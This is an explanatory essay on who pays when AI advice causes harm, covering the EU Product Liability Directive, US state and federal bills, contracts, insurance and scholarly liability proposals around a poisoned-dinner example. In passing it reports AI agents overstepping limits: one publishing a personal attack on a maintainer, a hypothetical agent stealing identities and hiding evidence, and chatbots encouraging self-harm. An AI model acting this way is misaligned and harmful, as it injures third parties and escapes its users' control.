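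The experiment provides little evidence about harmful advice, because the only accident that involved advice was the diet plan, and there the AI's advice was safe. None of the stories had a retailer, and all treated the developer and deployer as one company. The researchers reason that a developer and a deployer can divide responsibility between themselves by contract. That works if both can pay. If the nutrition company in the salt example went bankrupt and the user was penniless, the guest would collect only $300,000 under several liability, from the developer and the shop. A contract between the developer and the nutrition company would not get her the rest.

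## Statutes and contracts that fix the division in advance

Jurors divide fault after an accident, when it is too late to run another test or buy insurance. Legislatures can settle part of the division before an accident by deciding which businesses must pay for a defective product or which defences they may raise. Companies can settle another part between themselves by contract.

### Who pays under the EU directive

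The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law for products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", which left products launched on that day under neither law, and the European Union corrected it in May 2026. An app already on sale before that date stays under the old law until someone substantially modifies it. This generally means changing its performance or purpose in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee and that increases or changes the danger. A recipe app that starts writing diets for kidney patients might count as substantially modified.

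The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet, a question American courts are still arguing about. But according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. The EU's highest court took a similar view of the old law in *VI v. Krone-Verlag* (2021), holding that bad health advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction.

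The nutrition company will argue that its app did no more than the newspaper. The guest has the better argument, because she is complaining about a program that generates recommendations and lets poisonous ones through. The preamble also supports her, stating that a manufacturer remains liable for a product designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. But a preamble only guides interpretation, and no court has yet applied the directive to AI advice.

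A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This standard resembles the American consumer-expectations test, so the guest might win even if the deployer had installed the best affordable check. The deployer could escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That would be difficult, because asking the app about salt enough times will reveal it.

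People, but not companies, can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the man whose agent agreed to an expensive sponsorship at Davos would get nothing. The guest could recover her lost earnings because they resulted from an injury. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's decision to leave its AI agent's losses with the client.

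The deployer counts as the app's manufacturer because it developed the app and sells it under its own name. The developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the app defective. It has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or from instructions the deployer gave it. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the guest can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, she can sue a company that stores and ships the product, though software rarely needs one.

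Shops are liable for a defective product only if, when asked, they fail to name either a responsible business in the EU or their own supplier. The same rule applies to online marketplaces that look like the seller. The tub of pool chemical was not defective, so the shop owes the guest nothing under the directive, though she could still sue it for carelessness under national law.

Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any business. If the nutrition company had built its app on a model that volunteers gave away, the company would be the only manufacturer the guest could sue. That is reasonable because the company chose the model and earns money from it, but it leaves the guest with nobody else to sue if the company goes out of business.

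### Other people's conduct and the guest's evidence

Businesses liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, so the guest can collect full compensation from either the developer or the deployer. A third party's conduct, here the cook's failure to read the label, does not reduce what they owe her. Only her own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce or eliminate her compensation.

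The directive's preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. This suggests that the manufacturer remains liable even when someone else causes the harm deliberately, if the product should have kept that person out. But the directive does not define causation, so a national court could still decide that a chatbot's defect did not cause a murder.

A company that has compensated the guest can seek recourse from the others under national law. A small software firm can ask a larger manufacturer that uses its component to waive this right in their contract, but the waiver does not stop the guest from claiming against the firm.

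If the guest presents a plausible claim, a court must order the deployer to disclose relevant evidence, to the extent necessary and proportionate. The order can require the company to compile new documents, such as a summary of its safety tests, and present them in a form she can understand. Judges can protect trade secrets, and the company can ask for her evidence in return.

The guest still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help her:

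- The court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The preamble's example of a malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, and recommending pool cleaner as seasoning seems comparable.
- If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
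- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially for technical reasons, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption for technical difficulty would help least with the cook's state of mind, because that is not a technical question. The presumption about typical harm is more promising, because poisoning is the kind of harm an app that recommends poison would typically cause.

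### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

A directive instructs member states to pass laws, and many are late. When fewer than four months remained before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

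The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If Austria missed the deadline, a guest poisoned in Vienna could not rely on the directive directly against the nutrition company. Austrian judges would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed, and the guest might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

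The national laws will also differ a little. States may choose whether to compensate pain and suffering, and Finland will continue to deny companies the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language for the presumption that applies when proof is difficult. The directive does not expressly allow this, so the courts may have to decide whether it is permitted.

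The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It dealt with fault-based claims, including some that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination by an employer using AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

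The people who lost most from the withdrawal were those whom an AI system harmed more directly, for example by rejecting their job application. Victims of bad advice lost less, because the proposal's preamble excluded harm from a human decision when an AI system had only provided information or advice that the person took into account. The Commission reasoned that proving causation in such cases was no harder than in cases without AI. The poisoned guest would probably have gained nothing from the proposal.

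In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to revive the proposal. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari argued that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her argument does not address compensation, because the AI Act regulates companies to prevent harm and does not determine who pays an injured person. A revived proposal would help people like the guest only if it dropped the exclusion for advice.

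### California and Colorado

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Technology and business groups opposed an earlier version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the Assembly approved the final one by 78 votes to none.

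The defence that the AI acted by itself was weak anyway, and a similar one failed when Air Canada tried it. Companies can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that "any other person or entity" was at fault. An AI system is legally neither a person nor an entity, so under the statute it probably cannot be listed on the verdict form. Jurors can still shift the AI's share of the blame to the user. Judges will also have to distinguish the barred argument that the AI acted by itself from the permitted argument that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, though the two can sound very similar.

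A Colorado statute divides liability between developers and deployers, but only for discrimination. The law, SB 26-189, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions in areas such as employment, lending, insurance and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. It replaced a broader AI law that never took effect.

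If such a decision breaks Colorado's existing discrimination laws, a court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to their relative responsibility. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that the developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, documented or advertised. If a bank rejected mortgage applicants using a system made for sorting post, only the bank would therefore be liable.

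The nutrition app falls outside the statute because recommending a salt substitute is not discrimination. Finnegan notes that the statute also excludes consumer chat tools that nobody has contracted for or intended to use in important decisions. If its rule were extended to physical injuries, a developer that had advertised its model for dietary advice would stay liable to the guest, but one that called its model a general assistant would argue that nutrition was never an intended use. Courts should then consider how people actually use the model as well as how the developer advertises it.

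The statute's enforcement is also uncertain. xAI sued in April 2026 to block the earlier law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce that law, or any replacement, until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. That agreement would not necessarily stop a private person from suing under existing discrimination laws.

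### Bills in Congress and the states

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or a system that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. A deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused the system would be liable as a developer. The bill would restrict contract terms that limit this liability.

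If the nutrition company had fine-tuned the model, the guest could argue that the company had substantially modified it. If the company had only written a page of instructions, that argument would be weaker, though she could also argue that the company had developed a new AI system. The EU directive avoids most of this difficulty by treating any company that puts its name on a product as the manufacturer.

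The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Other proposals may replace it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI.

The AI LEAD Act would override state laws that conflict with it but let states give people stronger protection. President Trump wants a broader override. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked his advisers to propose legislation that would displace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state's tort law, and Congress has been reluctant to displace state law itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

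State legislators have proposed very different rules. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois and New York, among other states, that would apply product liability to AI systems. Some states have considered making developers and deployers jointly liable. Other bills would make companies pay for losses caused by misleading customer service chatbots. The current legislative terms in Illinois and New York end around the new year, so bills that have not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

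A few proposals would instead protect companies that follow a recognised risk-management programme, such as the framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. This would reward some useful work, but the framework covers risk management in general and contains no test for poisonous recipes. A court should treat compliance as evidence of care, not as a complete defence. Otherwise, the nutrition company could escape liability by documenting its compliance, even if it had never tested its app with a question about salt.

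### Contracts between developer and deployer

Companies can agree by contract how they will share a loss, without waiting for legislation. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that contracts will probably remain the most important legal framework for liability within the AI supply chain. For instance, a model's developer may use a contract to make the deployer responsible for testing and oversight.

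A liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. Suppose the nutrition company pays the guest her full $1,000,000, and the developer's fair share would be $400,000. If their contract caps all such claims at $60,000, the nutrition company recovers $60,000 and bears the other $940,000.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. Suppose the nutrition company has promised to indemnify the developer for any claim arising from its app, and the guest collects $1,000,000 from the developer. The developer can demand all of it from the nutrition company, but if that company has only $250,000 left, the developer bears the other $750,000. Developers offer indemnities too, but the well-known ones cover copyright claims and would not help a deployer whose customers have been poisoned.

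A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. OpenAI's policy, for example, forbids tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A deployer that breaks such a policy may lose access to the model and have to indemnify the developer. The policy is a sensible precaution if the developer enforces it, but it is mostly an excuse if the developer forbids dietary advice, for instance, while knowingly collecting fees from 300 diet apps.

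None of these terms binds the guest, because she never agreed to them. The House of Lords decided a similar point in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a Scottish case that English courts also follow. May Donoghue had no contract with anyone, because a friend had bought her the ginger beer, which allegedly contained a decomposed snail. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty of care. Two companies can agree who will finally bear the guest's loss, but their agreement cannot remove her claim. The EU directive also forbids companies to use a contract to limit their liability to the injured person.

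A contract can still hurt the guest indirectly. If a rich developer shifts all the risk to a small deployer, the deployer may go bankrupt, and under several liability she cannot collect its share from the developer. Some laws limit such deals. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* reports that Colorado voids clauses that indemnify a developer or deployer for its own illegal discrimination through these systems. The reasoning could extend to injuries, since a company that can pass on the whole cost of its carelessness has less reason to be careful. But a complete ban would stop companies from giving the risk to whichever of them can manage it more cheaply.

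### When the insurer excludes AI

An indemnity from a small company is worth little unless the company has insurance to cover it. Many businesses have a general liability policy that pays when they injure someone. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, including one for bodily injury arising from its use. If the nutrition company's policy contained that exclusion, the guest could win her case but the company could lack the money to pay her.

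The exclusion could also affect the shop. Insurers often use the phrase "arising out of", which many American courts interpret broadly. The shop's insurer might argue that the poisoning arose out of generative AI even though the shop only sold a tub. A retailer that uses no AI therefore has reason to check this wording as carefully as one that does.

Insurers have reason to be cautious because, as Clyde & Co explain, a defect in a widely used model can cause losses for many policyholders at once. If an insurer covers 300 diet apps that run on one model, a single faulty update could produce claims from all of them, whereas 300 insured restaurants would not be expected to all have kitchen fires in the same week. Special AI insurance could help, particularly if the insurer limits how many of its customers depend on the same model.

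### The same dinner in Europe and America

Suppose the app reached the market after 9 December 2026 in an EU state that has put the directive into law. The court accepts that the app and the model were defective and caused the poisoning. The cook has no money. In an American state with several liability, a jury again assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer, 10% to the shop and 40% to the cook.

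In the EU the guest can collect the full $1,000,000 from either AI company. If national law then divides the loss between the two companies in the same 20 to 30 ratio, the developer bears $400,000 and the deployer $600,000. (National law might also let them claim something from the shop, which the table ignores.)

| Situation | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Shop pays | Guest receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
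| EU directive, both AI companies solvent | $400,000 | $600,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Several liability, both AI companies solvent | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| EU directive, deployer bankrupt | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Several liability, deployer bankrupt | $200,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The developer has the most to lose under the directive, because its bill rises from $400,000 to $1,000,000 if the deployer fails. That gives it a strong reason to check that its customers are insured. The shop does better in the EU, unless the guest or one of the AI companies brings a claim against it under national law.

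The guest's advantage depends on proving that the model itself was defective. If the deployer's instructions alone caused the poisonous answer, the developer has a defence and, of the two companies, the guest can claim only against the deployer. If the deployer is also bankrupt, she recovers nothing from either company under the directive, whereas in the American state she could still collect the shop's share. Member states may set up a compensation fund for such cases, but they do not have to.

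If the cook had eaten alone, courts in the two systems would award about the same total. He would be the injured person, so a European court could reduce his compensation for his own fault. If it also put that fault at 40%, he would receive $600,000, the same as in an American state where 40% does not bar his claim. He might still prefer to sue in Europe, where he would not have to prove that either AI company had been careless.

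## Proposals for dividing responsibility, and their incentives

Most proposals for changing these rules rely on a prediction about incentives. A party that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it, so reformers look for the party that can do so most cheaply. They also want the guest to be compensated, but the party best placed to prevent an injury may not be able to pay for it.

### The developer pays without fault

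Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues for strict liability with the developer as the last resort. He thinks courts consider too few of a defendant's choices in negligence cases. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects them to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. A developer that has to pay for every injury must consider that question itself, even if regulators can't agree on how dangerous AI is. Strict liability also helps people like the guest most, because she was never a customer and couldn't switch to a competitor the way users of an unsafe app can.

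A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design is more modest. The developer would be liable if its AI system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, but only if neither the user nor a company that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals strangers' identities and hides the evidence. The bill might not help the poisoned guest much. The nutrition company could have foreseen that an untested diet app might recommend something poisonous, so the developer would escape this form of liability even if the nutrition company had gone bankrupt.

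Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a developer collects only part of the benefit of a general-purpose model, so making it pay for all the harm would lead it to withhold useful answers. For example, most people who ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe are trying to avoid an overdose, but a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused the answer would often save money by refusing. Weil would subsidise beneficial AI separately, and he thinks a valuable technology will attract investment even if developers pay for its harms. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change the decision about a particular question, since even a developer with a billion dollars of public money still saves by refusing to answer. His objection is convincing for good answers that a few people misuse, but it is weak in the salt example,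 because nobody benefits from a recommendation to eat pool cleaner.

Strict liability can also discourage safety measures. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls this a "perfection tax". Once a company installs a filter to block poisonous recommendations, every one that gets through departs from what the company intended, and so counts as a malfunction under the Third Restatement. The company might have faced less risk of liability without the filter. Geistfeld would ask instead whether the filter performed more dangerously than consumers expected after an adequate warning. That test removes the tax but gives considerable weight to a warning the guest never saw.

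### Reasonable care from everyone in the chain

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the problem that many legal rules depend on intent, which AI programs do not have as people do. A company might therefore reduce its liability by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this by judging the people and companies behind the program against an objective standard. Usually that means reasonable care, but a program that does a trustee's work would have to meet a trustee's higher standard. They see no reason to be more lenient, because the law sometimes protects speakers who make honest mistakes so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't silence them, and programs don't fear lawsuits.

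Ayres and Balkin's main example is a model that falsely accuses someone of crimes. One company may have trained the model, another fine-tuned it and a third offered it to the public, and each owes the care appropriate to its role. Designers should choose training material carefully, filter and test the output, and correct new problems as they appear. A warning doesn't excuse a careless design. Users should check an accusation before they publish it, although Ayres and Balkin expect this duty to weaken as models become more reliable. The approach applies easily to the salt example, and a court doesn't have to hold one party solely responsible.

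The guest would still have to prove what a company did wrong. That can be hard, as in Weil's example of the identity thief, where nobody may be able to name a precaution that would have stopped it. Ramakrishnan, who also prefers negligence, would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot that encourages a child's suicide. Courts have long allowed similar inferences, for example when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. A stronger version would make the company prove it was careful. Either version would help the guest a great deal, because she could show the jury the app's answer and leave the deployer to explain it.

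Ramakrishnan also thinks Weil underestimates negligence. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise find that releasing a model was negligent, even if nobody knew how to make it safer.

Ramakrishnan is less optimistic about liability as a way to discover dangers. A company that tests its model thoroughly creates documents that a plaintiff's lawyer can use to show that the company knew of the risk, so some companies may prefer not to look. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to make sure that developers investigate, whatever rule the courts adopt.

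Other scholars doubt that AI needs a single rule. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, points out that an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use negligence for some harms and strict liability, product liability or special legislation for others.

### The company that controls the setting

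In a 2024 post that Ramakrishnan cites, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued for limiting liability to products that a company builds for a particular kind of customer, which would exempt the makers of general-purpose models. Pearson also favours holding the deployer liable when it and the developer are different companies, because the deployer puts the technology into the hands of people who don't understand it and can teach them to use it more cheaply than anyone else.

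This position is attractive in the salt example because the nutrition company chose the subject, knows its customers and can test the app on thousands of questions about food. The developer would have to test for food, tax returns, roof repairs and everything else its customers might offer advice on.

Ramakrishnan calls complete immunity for developers indefensible, but he would not hold a developer strictly liable if a university carelessly fine-tuned the developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an economic argument against immunity, based on Steven Shavell's work on accident law. When several parties can each reduce a danger, any party that never has to pay damages will probably do too little about it. If 300 diet apps run on one model, the developer can protect all their users with one correction, while the deployers would have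 to find and block the same mistake in each app.

A defender of Ng's position could reply that deployers will demand safer models or a promise to cover their losses. A supermarket chain might get such a promise, but a nutrition company with ten employees has to accept the developer's standard terms. The deployer is often the right party to sue first, but that doesn't justify making it the only party that can be sued.

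### The user who chose to act

The cook was the last person who could have prevented the poisoning. Only he knew that a guest was coming, and he had the tub and its label in front of him. Holding him responsible would also leave companies free to answer questions frankly. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* takes roughly this view of ordinary generative AI, and Ayres and Balkin adopt a limited version of it when they ask users to check what they publish.

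Pearson objects that ordinary users can't tell which requests are dangerous. A user who feared liability would avoid many harmless uses, whereas a developer can identify risky uses and block only those. He proposes shielding careless users from liability, except those who have technical knowledge of AI, whose AI has already caused similar harm, or who chose an obviously dangerous system.

The first exception could undo the proposal. Pearson suggests that a company could make new users take a tutorial about AI's shortcomings, after which they would know enough to lose the shield. He sees this as a reason for companies to educate the public. But the law would then treat every customer who had watched a ten-minute video as an expert, and the loss would shift back to the people least able to pay it.

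### Insurance and no-fault compensation

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for every physical injury that arises from the use of AI, regardless of fault. He models the plan on workers' compensation, so an agency would award benefits from a fixed schedule and victims would give up their right to sue.

Logue would do this only under three conditions. First, the company must be able to prevent the harm at a lower cost than any other party that responds to incentives. Second, consumers must be unlikely to respond to incentives. Logue thinks they are unlikely to, partly because a health insurer doesn't raise a customer's premium for using a risky AI product. Third, the remaining injuries must be separate accidents whose cost an insurer can spread across many customers. He excludes financial advice because a market crash hits everyone at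 once.

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) replies that people would pay for the same protection twice. The guest may already have health insurance. If the nutrition company must also insure against her hospital bills, its customers will pay for that policy through the price of the app. Even if the app becomes safer, the public loses when the extra insurance costs more than the added safety is worth. Logue's point about premiums is a partial answer, because the guest's health insurance gives nobody a reason to improve the app.

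Logue's plan suits collisions with driverless cars better than it suits bad advice. So many people ask chatbots about their health that many of those who fall ill will have done so beforehand. The agency would have to decide which of their injuries arose from the answers, which brings back much of the dispute about causation. A single faulty model could also lead to many claims at once. That possibility already worries insurers, and it makes the risk look more like a market crash than Logue's third condition allows.

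A universal fund avoids the first problem. Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of who caused them, and it bars most lawsuits for compensation. The guest would receive treatment and most of her lost earnings without having to prove what the cook had read. But such a fund does little to make the app safer unless the company's contributions rise with the injuries it causes.

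### Yao's framework

Yao looks first at how the user and the AI were working together when something went wrong. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on what it takes for people to act together. Two people who paint a house together fit their plans to each other's, adjust as they go, and both know this. Yao argues that an AI agent imitates such a partner without being one, and that people get hurt when they rely on the imitation.

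He distinguishes three types of interaction: pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift. Collaboration can run in either direction, so the table has four rows.

| Interaction | Example | Closest existing rule | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the person controls each step | Calculator | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaboration: the person sets the goal and the AI chooses the method | Agent that bought the Davos sponsorship | Independent contractors | The AI companies, unless the user approved the method |
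| Collaboration: the AI makes the plan and the person carries it out | Salt replacement | Reliance on an expert consultant | Depends on what the user could learn about the advice |
| Autonomous drift: the AI pursues an aim nobody gave it | Companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | Employee who abandons the job | The developer |

Yao classifies each step separately, because one incident can contain several types. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog, so the work began as collaboration. Writing the attack was closer to drift. Publishing it was a serious step, and the agent should have asked first.

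Yao compares a person who follows AI instructions to a doctor who relies on a radiologist's reading, or a lawyer who relies on a forensic accountant. The consultant has the special knowledge, and the professional decides whether to act on it. The professional must question advice that is plainly absurd or outside the consultant's field, but can do so only if they know roughly where the advice came from and how certain it is. Yao would hold the company liable for negligent misrepresentation if the AI's interface hides this information, and would place more of the fault on the user if the interface shows it clearly and the user ignores it.

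The cook is more like the doctor's patient than like the doctor. A patient or client needs the same information as a professional but is much less able to challenge the advice, so the case against the nutrition company is stronger than Yao's comparison implies. The guest would also need a different rule, because Yao cites the section of the Second Restatement on carelessly supplied information that causes financial loss, and a separate section covers physical harm.

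A court would classify each step using the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's messages, the AI's answers, the tools it used and the permissions it had. The judge would look for a goal the user had set, check whether a chain of steps connected it to the harmful act, and ask whether the user had permitted or confirmed that act. Companies usually control these logs and may be the defendants. Yao would therefore treat a missing or selective log as evidence of a defective design and let courts shift the burden of proof to the company.

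He also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. A system would have to ask for confirmation before any step that is irreversible, expensive, legally significant or likely to affect other people. It would also have to show its sources and uncertainty when giving important advice, check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a record that nobody can secretly alter. Courts could verify these features without understanding how a neural network works. Some coding agents already ask permission before running commands, and Yao wants similar checks before an agent signs a contract or publishes an accusation.

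He accepts that people may click through confirmations out of habit, and that nobody has tested whether the standard would help. The standard also deals more with how a system presents advice than with whether the advice is good. For example, an app could recommend pool cleaner and still list three sources and a confidence of 92%.

Yao's treatment of drift also needs more support. In employment law, an employer is not vicariously liable for a worker who abandons the job to do something else. Yao uses this rule to protect the user, then makes the developer strictly liable for a design that allowed the drift. The developer's strict liability depends on product liability law, which some courts may refuse to apply to software.

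In the salt example, the log would show that the AI made the plan and the cook carried it out. If the answer gave no source and no hint of doubt, Yao's approach puts most of the fault on the AI companies. If the app had marked the answer as unverified and told the cook to check with a poison centre, the cook would bear much more of the fault. The framework is less helpful for dividing fault between the developer and the deployer, since Yao often names them together.

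The log is even less useful for judging the shop. It ends when the cook leaves the app, so it can't show whether the shop ignored three reviews from customers who had eaten the chemical. The court would need the shop's own records and the ordinary rules about what a seller should have known. If an AI agent had ordered the tub, a confirmation step wouldn't have helped either, because the cook believed the chemical was food and would have approved the purchase.

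### Two precautions, two companies

A simplified example shows why it matters how the law divides the loss. Suppose that one user in 10,000 poisons somebody and causes $1,000,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $100 per user. The developer can halve the risk with a filter that costs $15 per user, and the retailer can cut the risk by 60% with order checks that cost $10 per user. With both precautions, the expected harm is $100 × 0.5 × 0.4, or $20 per user.

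| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Filter only | $15 | $50 | $65 |
| Check only | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| Both | $25 | $20 | $45 |

The total cost is lowest when the developer adds the filter and the retailer does the check. Suppose the law makes the developer pay 20% of any harm and the retailer 10%, however careful they were, and other parties bear the rest. The filter saves the developer at most 20% of $50, or $10, so it won't spend $15. The check saves the retailer at most 10% of $60, or $6, so it won't spend $10. Neither takes its precaution, and the total cost stays at $100.

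No percentage split of the loss would give both the developer and the retailer enough incentive to take precautions. When the retailer is already checking orders, the filter prevents only another $20 of harm, so the developer would spend $15 on it only if it bore at least 75% of the loss. When the filter is already in place, the check prevents another $30, so the retailer would have to bear at least a third. Those shares add up to more than 100%. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that a similar problem arises generally in teams whose members must divide exactly what they produce together.

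A negligence rule can give both companies a reason to take precautions, because neither share is fixed in advance. Suppose the whole loss falls on whichever company omitted its precaution. If the retailer checks orders and the developer leaves out the filter, the developer saves $15 but faces $40 of expected liability. If the developer installs the filter and the retailer skips the check, the retailer saves $10 but faces $50. Both will therefore take precautions. They would do so even if each paid only for the harm its own precaution would have prevented, which is $20 for the filter and $30 for the check.

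This result assumes that both companies know the figures and care only about money, that every victim sues, that courts know which precautions are worth taking, and that the precautions work independently. If the check caught every case that the filter would have caught, adding the filter would prevent nothing, and requiring both would waste $15 per user. The example also leaves out how many people use the app. When both companies are careful, the victims bear the remaining $20, so the app's price doesn't reflect its full cost and too many people may use it. Strict liability would put that $20 into the price.

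Courts can set the standard of due care too low or too high. If they accept a disclaimer in place of the filter, the developer leaves the filter out and the total cost rises from $45 to $50. If they demand a filter that costs $30 and cuts the risk by 60%, the developer will buy it to avoid paying for the whole remaining loss, and the total rises to $56. Even if courts set the right standard, victims may be unable to prove that the developer was careless. When the retailer checks orders, the developer saves money by omitting the filter if fewer than 37.5% of victims can prove carelessness, because 37.5% of the $40 loss is $15, the cost of the filter.

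Liability deters a company less when the company can't pay in full. If the shop could pay only $8 of the expected $50, it would skip the $10 check. The developer would owe nothing because it had installed its filter, so victims would collect $8 and bear the other $42. The joint and several liability that Nguyen and colleagues propose would not help the victims, because it applies only to careless parties.

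Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a company could go bankrupt. In the example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it has a reason to do so, because a jury might then find that it was careful and owes nothing.

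### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for the result. The same can happen when ordinary lapses combine to produce a poisoned dinner that nearly kills someone. Suppose an engineer at the developer saw one odd answer about salt and assumed that customers would filter such things. The nutrition company ran 500 tests, and none produced a poison. A clerk at the shop took a strange review for a joke, and the tired cook barely glanced at the label.

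Some philosophers conclude that in such cases the total blame falls short of the harm, because each person did or knew too little to deserve much of it. But a small contribution alone is not enough of an excuse. Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' lunches. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go hungry and the bandits are plainly to blame. The bandits know what the others are doing, while the engineer, the clerk and the cook don't, and their ignorance is a better excuse than the size of their contributions.

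That excuse is weaker for a company. If the developer arranged its work so that nobody would ever put the odd answers together, it is to blame for that arrangement, even if every employee behaved reasonably. There may still be accidents for which nobody deserves much blame. The guest's need for compensation after such an accident is the best moral argument for insurance or a no-fault fund, but it is a poor reason to exaggerate the fault of whoever was closest to the harm.

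Shares of blame also need not add up to a whole, although shares of compensation must, because the guest should not receive more than she lost. If two people push a third off a bridge, and it took both of them to do it, each is guilty of murder. Derek Parfit made a similar point about rescues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Four people can save a hundred lives if all of them help, but one of them could go elsewhere and save fifty alone. If each rescuer gets credit for a quarter of the hundred, he should leave, since fifty is more than twenty-five. But if he leaves, the hundred die, so his help counts for all hundred lives, as does each of the others'.

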